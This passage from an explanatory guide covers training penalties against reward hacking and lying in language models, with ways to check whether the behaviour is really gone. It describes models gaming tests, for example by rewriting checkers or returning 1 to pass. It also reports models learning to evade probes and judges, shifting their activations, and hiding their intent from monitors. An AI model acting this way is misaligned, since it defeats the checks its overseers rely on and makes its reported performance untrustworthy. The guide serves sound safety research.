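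This protection depends on the reference model being honest. If the original coding agent already takes the shortcut half the time, a strong KL penalty will help preserve the habit. The starting models in this study had already been trained for honesty, which probably made the method look better than it would have without that training. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the largest systems, because developers have been lowering β to let reasoning models learn more from reinforcement learning.

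### Larger models

A larger model's activations separate lies from truth more clearly, which improves the detector. But a larger reward model also learns the reviewers' blind spots from fewer examples, and a larger policy may be better at exploiting them. The 2025 experiments, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend with size.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the test to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. Because the same β lets models of different sizes move different distances from their starting points, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 0.15. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest.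 The decline with model size was statistically robust in both families at detection rates of 80% and above, but noisier at lower rates, particularly for Qwen.

The largest model's lower rate of undetected lies is encouraging, but both models' rates are high. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of answers. They made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's, so the detector missed at least 34% and 14% of their lies, respectively. This assumes that the evaluation used the same threshold as training; a less sensitive one would account for part of the gap. The 99% figure was measured on pre-written lies, and the trained models told different ones.

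Hollinsworth and colleagues expected the arrangement to limit evasion because the detector only labels the data and never scores the policy directly. The detector also reads the original model's activations, so altering the policy's own activations does not help it evade detection. A designer who puts a detector directly into the reward for each rollout has neither safeguard.

### Detectors with random errors and real ones

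Wong and colleagues put detectors directly into the reward in a coding setting where a model can overwrite its own tests. Their simulated detectors made random errors, which approximates the case where the model has no pattern to learn. The 70%-accurate simulated detector did at least as well as the real detectors at both preventing hacking and preserving honest performance, although its break-even penalty of 4.9 was well above the actual 3.0. The main language-model judge should have done clearly better than this simulated detector, because in tests before training it caught 67% of hacks and flagged only 3.5% of other answers, which puts its break-even penalty at 3.1.

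The judge was first tested before the model had trained against it. In the first three training runs that used the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues found that the hacks it missed shared recognisable features, several of which became more frequent when the judge supplied the penalty. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so the model seems to have combined many small advantages.

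More capable judges remained more effective during training. Before training, the judge GLM 5.1 had a detection rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%, almost identical to those of Qwen3 235B, the main judge. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues compared only four judges and want more tested before anyone relies on this result. Letting a judge reason before answering did not reliably help, since it improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

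With a probe, a model can not only choose hacks that the probe already misses, but also change its own activations so that the same text gets a lower score. The researchers measured this second kind of evasion by giving identical text to the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1. With an ordinary probe penalty, the trained model's score was 0.24 lower on average. The model always learned to choose hacks that the probe missed first, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become its dominant behaviour. The shift was largely confined to the part of the network that the probe read. A reward that depended on the probe's output was enough to produce the shift, even though the algorithm had no access to the probe's inner workings.

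Better training data for the probe helped suppress hacking but did not reliably prevent the shift in activations. Wong and colleagues built a probe from three unmonitored hacking runs and used it as a penalty in repeats of those runs. The model neither hacked nor shifted its activations. In seven runs that differed mainly in the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but its scores drifted down by 0.32. A designer could easily regard these runs as successes and keep trusting a probe that had become less reliable.

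A falling probe score does not prove concealment, though. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, yet the probe initially flagged about 60% of its answers. By the end it flagged almost none, and the model's activations had shifted by about half as much as in a typical hacking run. All the early flags were false alarms, so the model had learned to give honest answers without triggering the probe. The probe became more accurate on those answers, but nobody knows whether it would still have caught a real hack.

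A similar problem arises when a monitor reads a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Cundy and Gleave summarise, found that penalising visible plans to hack can teach a model to hide its intent and keep hacking.

### When a detector holds up

Detectors do not always fail under this pressure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on programming problems with GRPO and several kinds of detector. The model could not edit the tests, but the prompt openly allowed it to write a program that recognised the visible test cases instead of solving the problem. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

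The main detector, HackTrace, reads the model's activations as it writes code. Each rollout's reward is 1 for passing, minus a weight times the detector's suspicion score, from 0 to 1. With a weight of 10, the best version reduced cheating to 1.5% of passing solutions on new problems over the first 120 steps. Honest passes rose from about 8% of attempts to 31%. The detector still distinguished cheats from honest solutions as the model changed.

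A detector based on word frequencies failed under the same weight. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest solution, so 0.5 is chance. This detector's AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, when 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats. The closest comparable figure for HackTrace is 0.5%, measured on new problems between steps 140 and 240. At an AUC of 0.14, honest solutions usually lose more reward than cheats. In effect, *q* has fallen below *f*, so a larger penalty favours cheating even more.

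Detectors that don't use activations can also be safe to use. Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector based on the structure of the code and whether it contained the visible test values. The model had not learned to evade it after 240 steps, and cheating stayed at 1.2%. The word-frequency detector relied on features the model could change while still cheating in the same way.

Other runs in the study failed for reasons unrelated to evasion, and the cheating rate alone would not have distinguished them from those that did involve evasion.

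| Detector and weight | Cheats among passing solutions | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, 10 | 46% in training, by step 240 | Nearly all cheats scored below 0.5 |
| HackTrace, 0.5 | 81% on new problems | Cheats scored 0.88 on average, but the penalty was too light |
| Self-report probe, 10 | None on new problems at step 360 | Honest solutions had also been losing reward, and 90% of attempts were blank |

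In the second row, the training problems included some with incorrect tests, which no honest solution could pass. Cheating still earned a reward of 0.56 after the penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. The detector worked, but the penalty weight was too small. With a weight of 10 on the same mix of problems, HackTrace reduced cheating to 2.7%.

The run in the third row used a probe that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. Late in the first 120 steps, the probe's false alarms penalised honest passing solutions by an average of 1.99, almost twice the reward for passing. By step 360, honest passes had fallen to 2% of attempts, so the absence of cheating was very weak evidence that the penalty had worked as intended. Honest passes did not decline in this way with a version of the probe trained on more complete labels.

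These results cover one model, and no run lasted longer than 360 steps. Jiang and colleagues note that they did not test deliberate attacks on the detector, so the only pressure to evade it came from the reward.

### Conditions that favour honesty

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on the kind of answers the model will produce, limited exploration, and strong regularisation toward a trusted, honest model. The detection rate is the easiest to get wrong, because a detector with a high detection rate can still raise many false alarms.

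Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other collections of true and false statements, then applied them to the original task. At a detection rate of 90%, the detector trained on matching data flagged 1.9% of honest answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while those trained on other data flagged between 43% and 67%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and between 3.7% and 14%. The detectors trained on other data limited undetected lies as well as the original one did, but a developer using them would have had to send far more honest answers to expensive reviewers.

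The developer could skip the reviewers and automatically give every flagged answer a score of −1. In the 2026 experiments, this worked about as well as review when false alarms were rare. At a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, a truthful answer earns 1.66 more than a lie on average. If the false-alarm rate rises to 67%, that advantage shrinks to 0.36, and much less evasion would erase it. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other systems' text flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own text reduced the problem.

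The detector's labels should also cover failed attempts, because an agent that isn't penalised for them can keep practising until one succeeds. When the model could edit its tests, Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful cheats had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting all attempts, successful or not. Most ranked attempted cheats as less suspicious than honest work. Training on every attempt raised the AUC to at least 0.96.

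Limiting exploration has greater drawbacks. DPO produced more honest behaviour, but it learns from existing answers, and designers use reinforcement learning on coding agents to find solutions nobody supplied. A strong KL penalty likewise restrains useful discoveries along with harmful ones. It is a good choice when the original model is competent and honest, but a poor one when the task requires the agent to learn a lot.

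A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Wong and colleagues found that in the runs where the main judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four were language models reading the same text. By contrast, HackTrace flagged 96% of the cheats in the run that evaded the word-frequency detector, and that run had not been trained against HackTrace. Designers should therefore prefer a backup that uses a different kind of evidence over one that is only a different model.

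None of these conditions removes the incentive to lie undetected. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, an undetected lie always received more reward than the truth, even in the runs that produced honest models. Those models were honest because they found too few such lies, or because the KL penalty for moving toward them was too large. Longer training, more exploration or a weaker KL penalty could therefore make them dishonest, even with the same detector.

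## How to check that the behaviour is gone

Suppose the coding agent's detector flags 12.5% of rollouts early in training and 6% at the end. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the agent could produce exactly these figures either by misbehaving less often or by learning to evade the detector.

| Stage | True rate of the shortcut | Detection rate | Rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |
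| End, if the penalty worked | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| End, if the agent learned to evade | 30% | 8.3% | 6% |

The number of penalties cannot separate these cases, so the designer needs evidence from somewhere else.

### From flags to a true rate

If the agent takes the shortcut in a share *p* of rollouts, the detector flags a share m = pq + (1 − p)f. Solving for *p* gives

p = (m − f) / (q − f)

Suppose a detector flags 6% of all rollouts, and is known to flag 30% of shortcuts and 5% of honest rollouts. The true rate of shortcuts is then (6 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 4%. In 1,000 rollouts, the detector would flag about 12 of the 40 shortcuts and 48 of the 960 honest rollouts, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

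The estimate depends heavily on *q*, and training against a detector tends to lower *q*. The same 6% of flags can mean very different things:

| Detection rate at the end of training | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 6% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate can drift too, because an agent may learn to do honest work in a way that doesn't trigger the detector. If f has dropped from 5% to 3% and q is still 30%, the true rate is 11%.

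The estimate also has sampling error, with a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n) / (q − f), where *n* is the number of rollouts. For 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so an estimate of 4% is compatible with a true rate of zero. Reducing two standard errors to one percentage point takes about 36,000 rollouts.

In the biography setting of Wong and colleagues, the improved probe's detection rate fell from 68% to about 30%. In tests before training, the probe also flagged 32% of acceptable biographies. If that false-alarm rate stayed the same, the probe would flag 32% of the output of a model that never hacked and about 30% of the output of one that always did. The share of output it flagged would therefore be almost useless for estimating how often a model hacks.

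### Reading what the detector passed

The easiest check is probably to have people read a random sample of unflagged rollouts. In the opening example, about 3 in 100 of these would contain the shortcut if the penalty had worked, compared with about 29 in 100 if the agent had learned to evade detection. One reviewer could tell which had happened in an afternoon or two.

Many review processes send people only the flagged rollouts, which are much less informative here. Shortcuts fall from 72% of flags early in training to either 20% or 42% at the end, depending on which explanation is right, so a reviewer would see the detector getting less precise in both cases.

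Reading some of each kind also gives up-to-date values for the formula. If a share *a* of flagged rollouts and a share *b* of unflagged ones turn out to be shortcuts, then

p = ma + (1 − m)b, and q = ma / p

With a = 20% and b = 3%, this recovers a true rate of 4% and a detection rate of 30%. It doesn't need any test from before training, but it does rely on the reviewers, who will also miss some shortcuts.

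### When no shortcut turns up

The chance that *n* independent rollouts contain no detected shortcut is (1 − pq)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−npq). That chance falls to 5% when npq is 3. So if a check finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as

3 / (nq)

at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean checks with q at 0.3, the agent could still be taking the shortcut in 0.33% of rollouts, or one in 300. If q has dropped to 8.3%, the bound rises to 1.2%.

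A check counts as clean if the detector raises no flag, or if a person examines the flag and correctly clears it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 3,000 rollouts would produce about 150 false alarms for that person to examine. The rollouts also need to cover many different tasks, since repeated attempts at the same 50 tasks provide little evidence about behaviour on others.

This kind of testing takes many episodes when even rare shortcuts matter. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester picking starting positions at random would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never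 fell, so the results gave no way to rank those 36.

Agents fail often early in training, which gives plenty of examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records from this period to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median number of episodes needed was 33 for the humanoid, compared with 110,000 under random testing. For a simulated car, it took 5 episodes compared with 1,000.

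A designer could similarly pick the coding tasks on which earlier versions of the agent cheated most. The agent will take the shortcut more often on those tasks than it does overall, so the designer has to weight the results, as with the simulated rare events discussed earlier. With such weights, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, in 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

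The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. This may not hold for an agent that has learned to evade penalties, because it could now be cheating on different tasks. Only replaying old failures is even riskier. One of the humanoids had learned to handle every starting position from which it had fallen in training but still fell from others. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

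Their simulator also recorded every fall. For the coding agent, a targeted search finds only the shortcuts that somebody or something can recognise.

### A measure that training never used

The best check is an exact one whose results have never been used to reward or penalise the agent. Khalifa and colleagues had one for the Countdown puzzles, and Wong and colleagues had the real programming tests. After training, Wong and colleagues also replaced the function name run_tests() with one of eleven others to distinguish a model that still exploits the loophole from one that writes run_tests() out of habit.

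Even these measures can contain errors. In the biography setting, a language model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and people agreed with its verdicts on 88.5% of 139 claims.

Where no exact check exists, the designer has to use a detector that played no part in training, preferably one that relies on a different kind of evidence. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable ready-made detectors are. It combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six language models on 5,021 labelled transcripts from six of those datasets. Each model estimated the probability that a transcript contained reward hacking, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag.

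Of the models with results on every source, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, and both were right more than 93% of the time. The best AUC was 0.962. False-alarm rates varied much more, from 2% for Gemini to 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

Results were weaker on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of transcripts in which an agent uses tools over many turns. On these, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, and their detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The published figures imply that Gemini caught about 94% of hacks on the other sources and about 66% on these two, with false-alarm rates of roughly 2% and 1%. If Gemini flagged 6% of a coding agent's rollouts, the true rate of hacking would be 4.3% under the first pair of rates and 7.7% under the second.

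Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, because the sources also differ in length, task, labelling and type of hack. The gap may be larger in practice, because they left out 153 transcripts of 32,000 tokens or more, all from MALT, and long agent sessions easily exceed that length. The models that produced the transcripts also had no incentive to evade these detectors.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of shortcut. The four stronger models were right on 98% to 100% of transcripts in the category where a model rewrites the code that computes its reward. They were right on only 54% to 72% in the category where it tampers with its surroundings, such as a test runner's time limit, though there were at most 43 examples. Good results on crude cheating are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect subtler kinds.

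Fine-tuning a detector can make its test results overstate how well it works on new sources. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on transcripts from all six sources, and it reached an AUC of 0.997 on new prompts from those sources. When they left each source out of training in turn and tested on it, the average AUC was 0.895. On one source, the AUC fell from 0.869 before fine-tuning to 0.729 after. The detection rate in the formula should therefore be measured on the agent's current rollouts, in the same format the detector will see. Just removing the written reasoning from transcripts raised one model's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered another's from 0.977 to 0.950.

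### More than one training run

Two training runs with the same penalty can end very differently because each agent finds different shortcuts at different times. Wong and colleagues therefore reported the share of their ten runs that failed, including runs that collapsed into wrong answers.

The average shortcut rate across training runs can hide differences between them. If nine runs end with no shortcuts and one ends with a rate of 90%, the average is 9%, the same as if all ten ended at 9%. In the first case the designer can discard the bad run, provided the checks can identify it, but in the second every model still takes shortcuts.

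A few clean training runs are weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. After *k* clean runs, the share of runs that would fail could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/k) at 95% confidence, which is 63% after three runs and 26% after ten. It takes 59 clean runs to bring this upper limit below 5%. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 hours on an H200 processor, so 59 runs are affordable for a model with 4 billion parameters. Developers of the largest models will not train 59 times, so they have to test the one model they have much more thoroughly.

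### Tasks unlike those in training

A penalty may teach an agent to leave one file alone without changing its general tendency to cheat. The Countdown-Code results on ordinary programming problems, mentioned earlier, are more informative when compared with the original model's cheating rate.

| Stage of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Cheating among solutions that passed HumanEval's visible tests |
|---|---|
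| Original model | 3% |
| After puzzle training without a penalty | 38% |
| After puzzle training with larger penalties | Down to 15% |

The penalty removed about two thirds of the increase on problems where it had never applied. But the rate there was still 15%, five times the original, so a designer who checked only the puzzles would have underestimated how often the model still showed the behaviour.

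In the puzzles, this model almost always cheated by rewriting the checking function. But on one HumanEval problem, which asked for a number's largest divisor, it wrote a function that always returned 1, with a comment saying this was to make the test pass. A tool that only checked for changes to the test file would have missed this cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues made two choices here that are worth copying. They calculated the cheating rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, since a model that failed every test would otherwise have a rate of zero. They also did not count every solution that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as cheating, because many contained ordinary bugs.

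GPT-5 Nano was used to identify the real cheats. It had the most false alarms in the RH-Detect comparison, but here it had a narrower task and had access to the hidden tests. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The drop from 38% to 15% is probably too large to be an artefact, but the 15% is approximate.

Sampling settings also affect the result. Without a penalty, the same model cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85% when it sampled with ordinary randomness. A designer should test with the settings users will have.

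### Training on without the penalty

A model that rarely uses a shortcut in tests can still return to it with further training. The closest evidence comes from the Countdown-Code experiments, before any penalty was applied. After supervised training on worked solutions that included a few cheats, the models almost never hacked, but several learned to exploit the checker within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so only when the solutions included cheats. The versions trained with and without cheats would both have passed a test before reinforcement learning, and only the further training revealed the difference.

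This suggests a test for penalised models, though these experiments did not try it directly. The designer copies the trained agent, continues training the copy on tasks with the loophole open and the penalty off, and counts the steps until it regularly uses the shortcut. The designer also needs to run the test on a model that never encountered the loophole, for comparison, because almost any learner will eventually find a shortcut that increases its reward.

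The relapse time roughly measures how much of the habit is left. In the one-parameter model of the coding agent, the push toward the shortcut is p(1 − p)g, so an agent that starts out taking the shortcut 0.1% of the time needs over nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. If the penalised agent relapses much sooner than the comparison model, the penalty has mostly hidden the shortcut instead of removing it. The designer should delete the copy afterwards, since the test trains it to cheat.

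A milder version of the test is to close the loophole, continue training on unrelated tasks, and then check for the shortcut again. This shows whether the agent forgets the penalty, as Lipton and colleagues' game-playing agents did, when nothing rewards the shortcut in the meantime.

### Whether honest work survived

The designer should measure how often the agent solves tasks honestly as well as how often it hacks, because an agent that submits blank files never hacks. The loophole should be closed when measuring honest work, as Wong and colleagues did, because the agent may otherwise pass by exploiting it.

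A single score can still be misleading. In the biography setting, performance is the sum of scores for detail, correctness and writing quality, minus a small deduction for overly simple prose.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Trained with no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Trained with the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
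| Trained with the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The model trained with no detector looks best by total score, even though only 11% of its claims were supported. The improved judge nearly eliminated hacking, but the model trained with it has the lowest total score of the trained models. For the coding agent, the separate parts of the score might be hidden tests passed, tasks attempted and a person's rating of the code's quality.

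### Symptoms and what to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fall, but people find many shortcuts in unflagged rollouts | The agent has learned to evade the detector | Measure q again on current rollouts, and try a detector that uses different evidence |
| Flags and honest passes fall together | Penalties on honest work have made giving up pay better | Read a sample of outputs, and measure f and the average reward for honest attempts |
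| The shortcut spreads while the detector still catches its usual share | The penalty is below break-even, or the algorithm shrinks it | Compare P with g/(q − f), and inspect the advantages of caught rollouts after normalisation |
| The share of flags hardly moves, whatever the agent does | q is close to f | Label a sample of both flagged and unflagged rollouts |
| Reviewers keep finding shortcuts, but the agent doesn't change | Their findings arrive after the update | Trace one finding to see whether it altered a reward used in training |
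| Most runs are clean and a few are full of shortcuts | Some runs found the shortcut, or an undetected form of it | Report the share of failed runs, and add seeds |
| The shortcut is absent on training tasks but appears on new ones | The agent learned a narrow rule about one file or prompt | Test other tasks and other forms of cheating, and compare with the original model |
| The shortcut returns soon after the penalty stops | The habit survived, or the agent forgot the penalty | Compare the relapse time with that of a model that never met the loophole |
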